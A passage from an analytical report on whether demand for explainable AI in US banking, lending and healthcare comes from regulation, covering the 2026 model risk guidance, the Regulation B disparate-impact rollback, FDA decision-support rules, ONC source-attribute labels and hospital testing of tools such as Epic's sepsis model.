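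This guidance "drove substantial compliance investment" by banks, particularly in regular validation cycles, documentation and the organisation of risk departments, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Orrick adds that industry feedback and OCC comments suggested the guidance had been applied more strictly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks. Some of the spending may therefore have gone to compliance paperwork, such as yearly reports on models that nobody had changed.

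The OCC later published a handbook for its examiners that dealt with AI directly. In it, the OCC suggested that banks consider a model's explainability when assessing its risks, according to Law360's *3 Ways to Limit Risks of Black Box AI in Financial Services*.

### What the new guidance asks of banks

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The OCC issued its own copy with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that also withdrew the handbook booklet and the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

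| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Independence of validators | Generally no stake in the result | Enough to stay objective, with less weight on reporting lines |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

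The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now presents interpretability as one option among several. If a bank finds it impractical to evaluate the theory behind a model, it can use other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Benchmarking means comparing a model's results with another model's. For example, a bank could run a logistic regression alongside its gradient boosting model and investigate only the applicants whom the two rate very differently.

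Companies that sell explanation software can now quote the supervisors to show that their product counts towards validation. But a bank can meet the same expectation with a second model, which its analysts may be able to build in a few days.

Some AI suppliers had wanted supervisors to give explanations less weight. Google's *Applying Existing AI/ML Model Risk Management Guidance* argued that extensive outcome testing should be "primary" in showing regulators that a model is fit for use, though it accepted that explainability had some uses. The 2026 guidance doesn't go that far. It keeps design review, outcome testing and monitoring as the three parts of validation, without ranking them.

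The biggest change for vendors may be in enforcement. Under the new guidance, failing to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can therefore no longer criticise a bank merely for lacking a document the guidance recommends. According to a footnote, the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of models. In the earlier illustration, this should reduce sales of hollow documents more than sales of real investigations. But examiners would still have to recognise a dangerous model, and that may be harder once banks keep fewer records.

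The guidance also lets banks save on validation by choosing simpler models. The agencies treat complexity as a source of risk that calls for closer checking, and they no longer count rule-based systems as models if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. If a bank gave up accuracy for a model that is easier to understand, it would be doing so partly to avoid a supervisory cost, so its choice would be weak evidence of voluntary demand.

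Orrick advised banks to take advantage of the changes by reviewing which of their tools still count as models, classifying some models as immaterial and rewriting policies built around fixed validation cycles. Banks that follow this advice should need fewer hours from validation staff. Banks with $1 billion to $30 billion in assets have the most to cut, because they used to be part of the guidance's main audience and no longer are. If their spending on validation hardly changes over the next few years, they probably valued it for its own sake, or feared that stricter rules would return.

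### The AI that the guidance left out

Another footnote excludes generative AI, which includes large language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The agencies called these systems "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to decide on suitable controls. They also planned to ask the public for information about how banks use AI.

By June, regulators had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations without waiting for the answers, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, an umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) notes that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Many of these banks are presumably too small to be the main audience for SR 26-2. By October,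 regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

That autumn, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a presidential order. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls depends on the damage a system could do, not on how sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

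The framework's sixteen components include human oversight, performance monitoring, testing, documentation, and reporting and transparency, but none is titled explainability or interpretability. A bank could use explanations as evidence under several of these headings. It could also satisfy an examiner without anyone knowing how a system reaches an answer, by restricting what the system may do, having staff approve its actions and testing its results.

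Vendors quickly noticed the gap in SR 26-2. In August, CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) warned banks not to take the exclusion as "a green light", because examiners were already asking how they govern such systems. Another software company, ValidMind, has published a guide that organises validation around SR 11-7's main headings, beginning with an inventory of models. Both companies evidently expect supervisors' questions to matter to their customers. But marketing only shows what sellers think will persuade buyers, so it can't establish what buyers would do without a supervisor.

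### The end of disparate-impact liability under Regulation B

Disparate-impact liability covers unequal effects that nobody intended. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years, and as a result approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants. Under the old Regulation B, the lender could be liable even if it had never considered race. It could defend the rule by showing a legitimate reason for it, such as a link to missed payments, but it could still lose if a different rule would have served the same purpose with a smaller gap.

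That last condition gave lenders a reason to pay for a search for fairer alternatives. A lender that had already searched could adopt an alternative, or show that none would work, before anyone sued.

The Federal Reserve Board recognised disparate-impact liability when it wrote Regulation B in the 1970s. In its rule of April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21, the CFPB concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise it. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special lending programmes for groups that have trouble getting credit.

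Other federal agencies took the same position on unintended effects. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

### What BLDS and SolasAI told the court

On May 27, two non-profits and two companies asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the CFPB's rule. The non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, were the first consumer advocacy groups to challenge it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). The companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sell analysis that helps lenders comply with fair lending law.

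Lenders hire BLDS, a statistical consultancy founded in 2011, to look for unequal effects in their credit policies and models, find alternatives and help them prepare for examinations. It also supplies expert witnesses. SolasAI, founded in 2021, licenses software that measures the gap between groups in a model's results, identifies the factors behind the gap and suggests other versions of the model. It was one of the seven companies in FinRegLab's study. This list of factors is a kind of global explanation and does not give individual applicants the reasons for a refusal.

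National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the rule removes lenders' "primary incentive" to hire BLDS to reduce disparate-impact risk. BLDS reported that clients had already cut spending on its services, and it expected the harm to grow once the rule took effect. SolasAI reported similar cuts. It also said that prospective clients had paused talks because they expected the rule, and that it had had to delay a capital raise based on its disparate-impact product.

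SolasAI had also expected to grow by checking the models that lenders use for marketing. Under the old regulation, a lender's choice of where to advertise could count as illegally discouraging applicants. The new regulation covers only spoken and written statements, so a lender has less reason to check a model that decides who sees an advertisement.

The timing fits derived demand. The CFPB had proposed the rule on November 13, 2025, and the complaint came almost two months before the rule took effect, so clients were cutting back while the old liability still applied. A lender that valued the analysis mainly for what it revealed about its own lending would have had little reason to pause over a proposed change in the law.

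### How far the complaint can be trusted

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff has to show that the rule harmed it, so both companies had a reason to emphasise their losses and blame the rule for them. They did not give revenue figures or say how many clients they lost or by what percentage spending fell. The CFPB may never get to examine their accounts, because the judge will decide the case mainly on the agency's rulemaking record, without the usual exchange of evidence, as Consumer Finance Monitor explains.

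The phrase "primary incentive" is also less informative because lawyers drafted the complaint. The National Fair Housing Alliance used almost the same sentence about its own technical advice and about FairLens, its platform for testing models, so the phrase was probably a standard argument and not a separate finding about what BLDS's clients wanted. The lawyers also had no reason to mention lenders that kept their contracts.

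Yet a company trying to raise capital does not normally want investors to read that demand for its main product depends on a legal liability, or that its clients are already spending less. The claim that demand fell is therefore believable, although the size of the fall is unknown.

The fall is hard to interpret because the CFPB may have discouraged lenders from buying, as well as removing a reason to buy. According to the two companies, the agency took the position that reducing disparate-impact risk itself encourages or requires lenders to treat people differently by race or sex. They argued that this signalled to lenders that the agency might consider their analyses illegal.

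A hypothetical lender shows the difference. It pays $100,000 a year for an analysis of its models, which it values as follows:

| Reason for buying | Value before the rule | Value after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from federal claims | $80,000 | $0 |
| Protection from state claims | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Finding good borrowers it would have refused | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $115,000 | $35,000 |

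The lender buys the analysis before the rule and cancels it afterwards, but it would still pay up to $35,000 for a cheaper version, and $15,000 of that is voluntary demand. A vendor that sees only the cancellation might wrongly conclude that the lender never wanted the analysis. If the lender also feared that the CFPB would use the analysis as evidence of deliberate discrimination, and put the cost of that risk at $40,000, it would refuse the analysis even for free, although the $15,000 benefit would be unchanged.

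According to the complaint, Rise Economy encouraged one lender to start a special lending programme for small businesses. The lender pointed to the restrictions in the proposed rule and suggested that Rise Economy raise its concerns with the CFPB. Because the lender was avoiding a programme that the agency planned to restrict, its caution doesn't show how much it valued the programme or any analysis to support it.

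Mortgages could provide a cleaner comparison. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact liability under it. Credit cards and car loans depended on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If lenders cut their spending on disparity analysis for cards and car loans but kept it for mortgages, the legal duty would be the likely explanation, because fear of the CFPB's new position or a general loss of interest should affect all three. BLDS and SolasAI could make this comparison from their invoices.

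Even clear evidence about disparity analysis would not show what lenders would pay to explain individual refusals. A lender can cancel SolasAI's software and still operate its credit model, but if it cancels the software that produces its refusal reasons, it needs another way to write the notices that the law still requires. The closest test of demand for those reasons came in 2025, when the CFPB withdrew its two circulars, but the withdrawal left the duty to give reasons in place.

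### What finance firms buy and what they get for free

Lenders rarely need to pay for software to calculate explanations. SHAP and LIME are free, and FinRegLab's study found no significant difference in performance between open-source and commercial tools. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 81% of UK financial firms using AI apply some explanation method, but a firm whose analysts run a free package once a year would count as a user, having spent perhaps a few hours' wages and nothing on software.

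Lenders pay mostly for the work surrounding the calculation, which includes connecting the tool to the bank's data, grouping related inputs, matching them to reason codes, checking the results and keeping records. Vendors charge for this in different ways. Upstart includes explanations in a lending platform, Zest AI sells lenders the credit models that its tools explain, SolasAI licenses software and BLDS sells its staff's time. Other companies sell systems that track a bank's models and store the evidence validators need. Lenders buy each product for a different legal reason, and regulators did not loosen all the underlying rules equally.

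| Product | Main US legal or supervisory reason to buy | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusal notices | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The duty remains; the CFPB withdrew guidance on complex models in 2025 |
| Analysis of group disparities | Liability for unintended discrimination | The CFPB removed it from Regulation B in 2026 |
| Validation and record-keeping | Bank supervisors' guidance | Supervisors relaxed it in April 2026 |
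| Controls for generative AI | Examiners' questions about a bank's risks | Scrutiny grew during 2026 |

If demand comes mostly from the rules, sales of disparity analysis should have fallen most, while sales of tools that give reasons for refusing credit should have held up. Vendors of validation software should also be shifting their marketing towards generative AI, as CIMCON did. If lenders mainly want to understand their models, the rule changes should have had much less effect, because an unexplained fault in a credit model costs a lender as much after April 2026 as it did before.

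Voluntary demand is most likely to survive in model validation. A bank that finds an error in its credit model before lending can avoid losses on its loans. By contrast, most of the benefit of fairer treatment goes to applicants, and a lender that corrects a disparity gains only if the newly approved borrowers are profitable. The losses of BLDS and SolasAI may therefore overstate how much demand would fall for explanations that help a bank make money.

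### States and courts may restore the duty

States also put legal pressure on lenders. Massachusetts's 2025 settlement with Earnest covered both discrimination and inaccurate refusal reasons, so it gave lenders a reason to keep buying help with both. It was a single case in one state, and the $2.5 million settlement is small for a national lender. But a lender that operates in many states may find it simpler to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere than to maintain different models. Colorado's new duties on AI refusals will add to state pressure from January 2027, while federal demands are falling.

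These state duties make continued spending as hard to interpret as cancellations. A bank that still pays for disparity analysis in 2027 might value the results, or it might be worried about violating Massachusetts law. It might also expect a future administration to resume federal enforcement, in which case dismantling its compliance department would cost more than it saved.

The courts could restore the federal liability sooner. The plaintiffs in the Washington case did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which could have kept the old rule in force during the lawsuit. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, both sides are asking Judge Beryl Howell to decide the case without a trial, and their written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The losing side will probably appeal. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second challenge,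 suing the CFPB in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

If the plaintiffs won and clients returned to BLDS and SolasAI soon after the court restored the liability, with no change in products or prices, that would be better evidence of derived demand than the complaint. The companies would also have less reason to exaggerate, since they would no longer need to prove harm.

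## What US law asks medical software to explain

US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model they use. Makers of medical software face two different rules. Under the first, software can avoid regulation as a medical device if it lets doctors check its recommendations for themselves. The second, which ends on December 28, 2026, requires suppliers of hospital record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and tested. The first rule shows what vendors can pass off as an explanation when they benefit from giving one. The second provides some evidence on whether hospitals read what vendors must disclose.

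### Software that a doctor can check

Clinical decision support software advises health professionals about patients, for example by suggesting that a doctor test someone for diabetes. In December 2016, Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act to take some of this software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, calls the exempt kind "non-device" software, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

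1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

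Only the fourth criterion calls for an explanation, and it depends on the maker's intention. As worded in Haynes Boone's *A new era for clinical decision support software*, the software must be "intended for the purpose of enabling" the review. That wording doesn't require proof that any doctor has carried out a review, or that doctors who did made better decisions. The exemption therefore doesn't depend on whether the explanation helps anyone, which was the second test of understanding.

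The FDA largely decides what counts as a "basis". According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that the software or its label identify the intended use, the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA clinical decision support software guidance refresh* adds that the software should show the health care professional the relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is unknown.

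Suppose the label on a diabetes tool states that the maker built it from the records of 80,000 adults, that it uses age, weight and family history, and that it found 80% of undiagnosed cases in a trial at another clinic. The screen also shows that this patient's recorded weight is four years old. A doctor who reads that can weigh the patient again before ordering a test, but still can't tell how much the recorded weight contributed to the recommendation. The label would read much the same whether the tool was a ten-line scorecard or a large neural network.

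### What the FDA changed in 2026

In 2022, the FDA issued guidance on how it interprets the criteria. It revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a replacement on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such changes without seeking public comment. They also note that the January 6 text never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. A vendor whose tool uses a language model therefore has to work out for itself what would count as the basis for the model's advice.

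The revision mostly favours vendors. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA now more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation. The agency also named some products that it would consider devices but choose not to regulate. DLA Piper (2026) cites software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report containing a specific diagnostic recommendation, for the radiologist to review and finalise. Software that analyses the scan itself remains a device.

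That boundary depends on the software's inputs. An image model that explained every diagnosis very well would still fail the first criterion, so its maker can't avoid regulation by explaining the model's output.

### Following a sepsis alert through the criteria

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients can deteriorate within hours. A hypothetical sepsis alert checks each patient's record every 15 minutes and messages a nurse when the predicted risk passes a threshold. The table compares this alert with the diabetes tool, which a doctor consults during a routine appointment.

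| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Diabetes tool |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably passes if it uses only laboratory results, but doubtful if it reads a continuous signal from a heart monitor | Passes |
| Medical information | Passes | Passes |
| Recommendation to a professional | Failed under the 2022 guidance because the decision is urgent; unclear since 2026 | Passes |
| Independent review of the basis | Probably fails, because the nurse has little time | Can pass |

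The third row is unclear because the FDA changed where it addresses urgent decisions, which it discussed under the third criterion in 2022. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), the agency now addresses them under the fourth, because a professional may be unable to review the basis for a time-critical recommendation. But the National Law Review found at least one passage that still applies the old limit under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. According to the same article, the FDA will also consider how far the software automates the decision.

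For the sepsis alert, the outcome is probably the same under either criterion. Covington concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software hasn't changed, and that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A better explanation would do little to help the vendor qualify for the exemption, because the nurse lacks time to read it. The exemption therefore gives vendors the least reason to explain time-critical tools, whose advice staff are most likely to follow without checking.

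### Whether the exemption makes vendors explain more

The vendor of the sepsis alert could try to qualify by changing the product. It might replace the urgent message with a list of patients for doctors to review on morning rounds, and show the laboratory results behind each name. Katten advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to follow the FDA's clarifications when designing their software, and above all to invest in labels and screens that support independent judgement. Lawyers evidently think such changes are worth paying for, but their advice doesn't show that vendors made them. A researcher could check by comparing the labels and screens of the same products before and after the 2022 guidance.

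Even if many vendors did redesign their products, their demand for explanation would be derived from the savings on regulation. Suppose that avoiding device regulation saves the maker of the diabetes tool $500,000, a label that satisfies the FDA costs $40,000, and software that accurately shows how each input affected each patient's result costs $200,000. The maker would pay for the software if nothing less satisfied the FDA. Since the label is enough, it buys the label and spends $160,000 less. The maker will explain its product if the savings exceed the cost, but it will buy the cheapest explanation that meets the FDA's standard.

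Readable models have no advantage under the FDA's list of recommended contents, because a maker can describe how an opaque model was developed and validated just as well. The maker might still decide that a simpler model is easier to describe.

### Why a device can be cleared without explaining itself

Software that fails any of the criteria may need the FDA's permission before it goes on sale. The FDA had authorised nearly 700 AI-enabled devices by early 2024, according to a review by its staff, *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024). The most common route to market is 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In practice, this means that the two have the same intended use and comparable safety and effectiveness.

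Outcome testing can supply much of that evidence. For example, the maker of software that looks for bleeding on brain scans might run it on 1,000 scans that specialists have already read, 200 of which show a bleed. If the software flags 190 of the 200 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, it catches 95% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clear scans. The FDA can then check whether it performs at least as well as a device already on the market, without knowing which features of a scan either one relies on.

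This is a sensible way to judge a device that makes a checkable claim, but it has the same weakness as outcome testing of credit models. If all 1,000 scans came from one manufacturer's scanner, the 95% might not hold at a hospital with a different scanner. An explanation of the model's reasoning might reveal that it relies on a quirk of that scanner, but a buyer can guard against the problem much more easily by asking where the scans came from and repeating the test on its own scans.

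In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for making machine learning medical devices transparent. The agencies recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when it is available. So a maker that can't explain its model's logic can still follow the principles.

### What makers publish about medical AI

Makers of medical AI often leave out the details a hospital would need to judge a test result. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 products on how much information was available about their intended use, development, ethics, validation and cautions for users. It assessed product documentation generally, not only the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. The table shows how many products had some of the information available.

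| Information | Products, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What data the product takes in | 14 |
| What it predicts | 14 |
| Summary of the method | 7 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Number of training examples of each kind | 5 |
| When the training data were collected | 3 |
| How people labelled the training data | 3 |

All 14 makers disclosed what a customer needs to operate the product, but far fewer disclosed information that would help a customer question it. The four products without scientific publications scored lowest, so researchers' papers probably supplied much of the information, rather than material written for buyers.

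Some makers may be unable to say more. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* asked similar questions about three medical AI tools and gave full, half or no credit for each answer. Two tools scored 67% and the third 59%. The main obstacles were business constraints and limited information about data from outside sources. A firm that trained its model on another organisation's scans may not know who labelled them.

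Hardly any of these missing facts require research into a model's internal workings. They concern how people built the model, and a maker could record most of them at little cost if it started early enough. If makers don't publish even these, they probably see little commercial benefit in publishing facts that are harder to obtain.

### A label for predictive tools

In January 2024 another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), used a new rule to try to make vendors disclose such facts. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals reported having it in 2021. The rule required vendors of certified software to provide "source attributes" for their predictive tools by the end of 2024. According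 to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, this covered any predictive tool that a vendor supplied as part of its certified product, even if another company had built it.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of the 31 attributes and notes that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description directly or through a link. The table shows some typical attributes, with invented entries for the sepsis alert.

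| Attribute | Invented entry | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and funding source | Built and funded by the record system's vendor | Look for conflicts of interest |
| Output | Risk of sepsis in the next six hours | Check that this is what the ward needs |
| Intended and out-of-scope uses | Adult wards; not for children | Turn it off on the children's ward |
| Training data | 200,000 admissions to three city hospitals | Compare with the hospital's own patients |
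| External validation | None | Test it on past records before using it |

Like a lender's documentation, these entries can expose faults in how a model was built, though none of them explains why the alert went off for a particular patient. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a tool that many hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The tool treated high healthcare costs as a sign of medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, they tended to cost less, and the tool underestimated how ill they were. A label stating that the tool predicted costs would have given hospitals a reason to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

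### How the duty ended

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes, less than a year after the first certified products to carry them went into use. It also proposed to drop a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. In the Federal Register (2025), the agency argued that clinicians lacked the time or training to use the attributes, that the expected benefits had not appeared, and that the requirement held back innovation. It also accepted developers' complaint that other technology companies could sell similar tools without the same obligations.

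ONC adopted the change on October 26, 2026. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The proposal would have removed 34, so ONC dropped many of its planned cuts but kept this one. ONC estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents record system vendors, broadly welcomed the rule.

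Most commenters opposed the proposal to remove the label, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The article adds that many tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves a federal nondiscrimination rule as their only remaining federal minimum standard. That rule requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex or age. The California Department of Justice argues that this will be much harder without the labels.

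The loss may be smaller for tools that rely on the Cures Act exemption. The "basis" that the FDA recommends for them includes the intended use, the patient population, the inputs and an account of development and validation. It overlaps heavily with the source attributes, so a vendor that wants to stay exempt still has a reason to disclose most of them. It has less reason to say who funded the tool or to keep the details up to date.

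### Whether anyone opened the label

ONC wrote in its proposal that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the disclosures had led any hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. If hospitals made no use of the disclosures, they served only to comply with the rule.

But the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nobody looked at the source attributes. Record system vendors are best placed to count how often users open them, and the vendors' trade association had asked ONC to lighten the requirements. Vendors can count this kind of use. To support a different cut in the same proposal, ONC cited a report that customers of Epic, a large vendor, had used its software to reconcile 66 million medication entries. ONC gave no comparable count for source attributes.

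A low count of label openings could also mislead. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters thought the label's real readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. If a committee read the label of each of a hospital's 40 predictive tools once before approving it, the count would be only 40, while the tools might send clinicians thousands of alerts a week. Those 40 openings could still matter more than any number at the bedside, because a committee can refuse to install a tool.

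ONC originally estimated that the disclosures would save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, because hospitals that could compare models would choose more sensitive ones. For that to happen, a hospital would have to read the label, recognise a weak model, find a better one and be willing to switch. A hospital whose sepsis alert comes bundled with its record system may be unwilling to switch even if it finds a better model. ONC later wrote that it understood the benefits were not materialising, but it had seen no research showing which step was failing.

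The best evidence on the other side comes from California's Attorney General, who began asking hospitals about their decision tools in August 2022. Many hospitals replied that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and that vendors withheld important information as proprietary. The labels might have filled that gap, but the Attorney General's letter gives no example of a hospital that used them once it had them.

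The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In about 90% of more than 150 responses, its members rated transparency in AI as important. Like the executive surveys described earlier, this measures stated demand, and the respondents had chosen to join an organisation that promotes responsible AI. The coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, which is more persuasive evidence because it went beyond the federal requirement. However, the cards were free, so their adoption does not show that hospitals would pay for them or that anyone reads them.

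Labels can be wrong as well as unread. The letter notes that Texas settled in 2024 with a healthcare AI developer over allegedly false claims about its products. A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients doesn't have to rely on the developer's description. The letter also cites a 2021 study in which outside researchers tested a widely used sepsis model on hospital patients, and a 2022 news report that Epic had overhauled a sepsis model criticised for faulty alarms. Both came before the labels existed, so at least some of the pressure to improve sepsis alerts came from people who checked the results.

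Once the duty ends, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require them in purchase contracts and again with every update. Contracts signed in 2027 will therefore be better evidence of voluntary demand than anything the rule produced, particularly where a vendor charges for the information or a hospital rejects a tool that lacks it.

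## What hospitals buy and whether explanations help clinicians

Without the federal label, US hospitals will have to decide for themselves how much they want to know about the predictive tools they buy. Surveys suggest that hospitals favour tools that come with their record system, and that more of them now test those tools for accuracy and bias. The case for also paying for explanations depends on whether they help clinicians, and trials have had mixed results.

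### How a purchase proceeds

The clinicians who would read an AI tool's explanations during a shift usually have only part of the say in whether their hospital buys it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that among hospitals using predictive AI, 66% held a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, 60% held department heads accountable, and 41% held IT staff accountable. About three-quarters named more than one group.

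The committee will probably look first at what its record system offers. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used tools from their record system's vendor. These tools already have the patient's laboratory results and can show warnings on a screen that nurses have open. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that hospitals using Epic, the leading record system, were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than otherwise similar hospitals with other systems. A competitor with better explanations would have to overcome that advantage.

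In 2020 NHSX, then the technology unit of Britain's National Health Service, published *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care*, which sets out ten questions for hospitals to work through. They cover the problem to be solved, regulatory approval, performance, use in practice, staff support, ethics, data protection, maintenance, fair procurement and the contract. None is directly about whether the product can explain an output. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, has similar priorities. It recommends that before using a tool, hospitals require evidence from settings like their own, a clear clinical action linked to each output, and a workflow that can absorb the extra work.

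A careful hospital then runs the tool silently on its own patients and compares its warnings with the patients' outcomes. If the results are good, the hospital negotiates a contract covering price, support and liability. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* recommends that contracts require vendors to supply updated validation data and disclose known weaknesses for particular groups of patients. A vendor could refuse or charge for this information, and either response would give some indication of its value.

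Hospitals pay for AI software and can rarely pass on the cost of explanations, because US insurers mostly pay for treating the patient, whatever software the hospital uses. Medicare has sometimes paid hospitals extra for technology that is new, costly and a substantial clinical improvement, but explainability has not been one of its criteria. To justify their cost, explanations therefore have to improve care, reduce lawsuits or make staff more willing to use the software.

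### How many hospitals test their tools

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their software every year. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues cover two years of the survey and separate hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some.

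| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least some for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored at least some after installation | Not asked | 79% |

The lower figures from Nong and colleagues appear to match the stricter measure for 2023. Testing became more thorough on both measures. The federal label may have encouraged this, since vendors had to provide the label by the end of 2024.

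Hospitals reported these answers themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and a "test" could be anything from a month-long trial to a brief look at last year's alerts. In 2024, only about 3% of respondents said their hospital had not tested for accuracy, and about 5% said it had not tested for bias. Another 15% did not know about accuracy testing and 21% did not know about bias testing, and some of their hospitals had presumably not tested.

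Hospitals were more likely to test models they had built than models from their health record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals know least about the models they buy, but a hospital that can build a model has the staff to test one. Nong and colleagues thought that other hospitals might skip testing because of its cost, or because they lacked technical skill, had no financial incentive or believed nobody required it (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). Hospitals that won't pay to test a model are unlikely to pay for an explanation of how it works.

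By 2025, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, and about two-thirds used predictive AI. The predictive AI figure, from Richwine and colleagues, is lower than the 71% that Chang and colleagues report for 2024, but this doesn't show a decline, because Richwine and colleagues count hospitals that didn't know whether they used it as non-users, while Chang and colleagues exclude them. Seventy-seven percent of hospitals used generative AI, mainly software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit. Doctors can check these notes against their memory of the visit, so they need an explanation less than they do for a risk score.

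### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is one of the easier kinds of model to read. Outsiders still couldn't examine it, because Epic chose to keep it proprietary.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, in 7% of which the patient developed sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the usual alert setting, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to figures cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would flag about 190 patients, including 23 with sepsis, and miss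 the other 47 sepsis cases.

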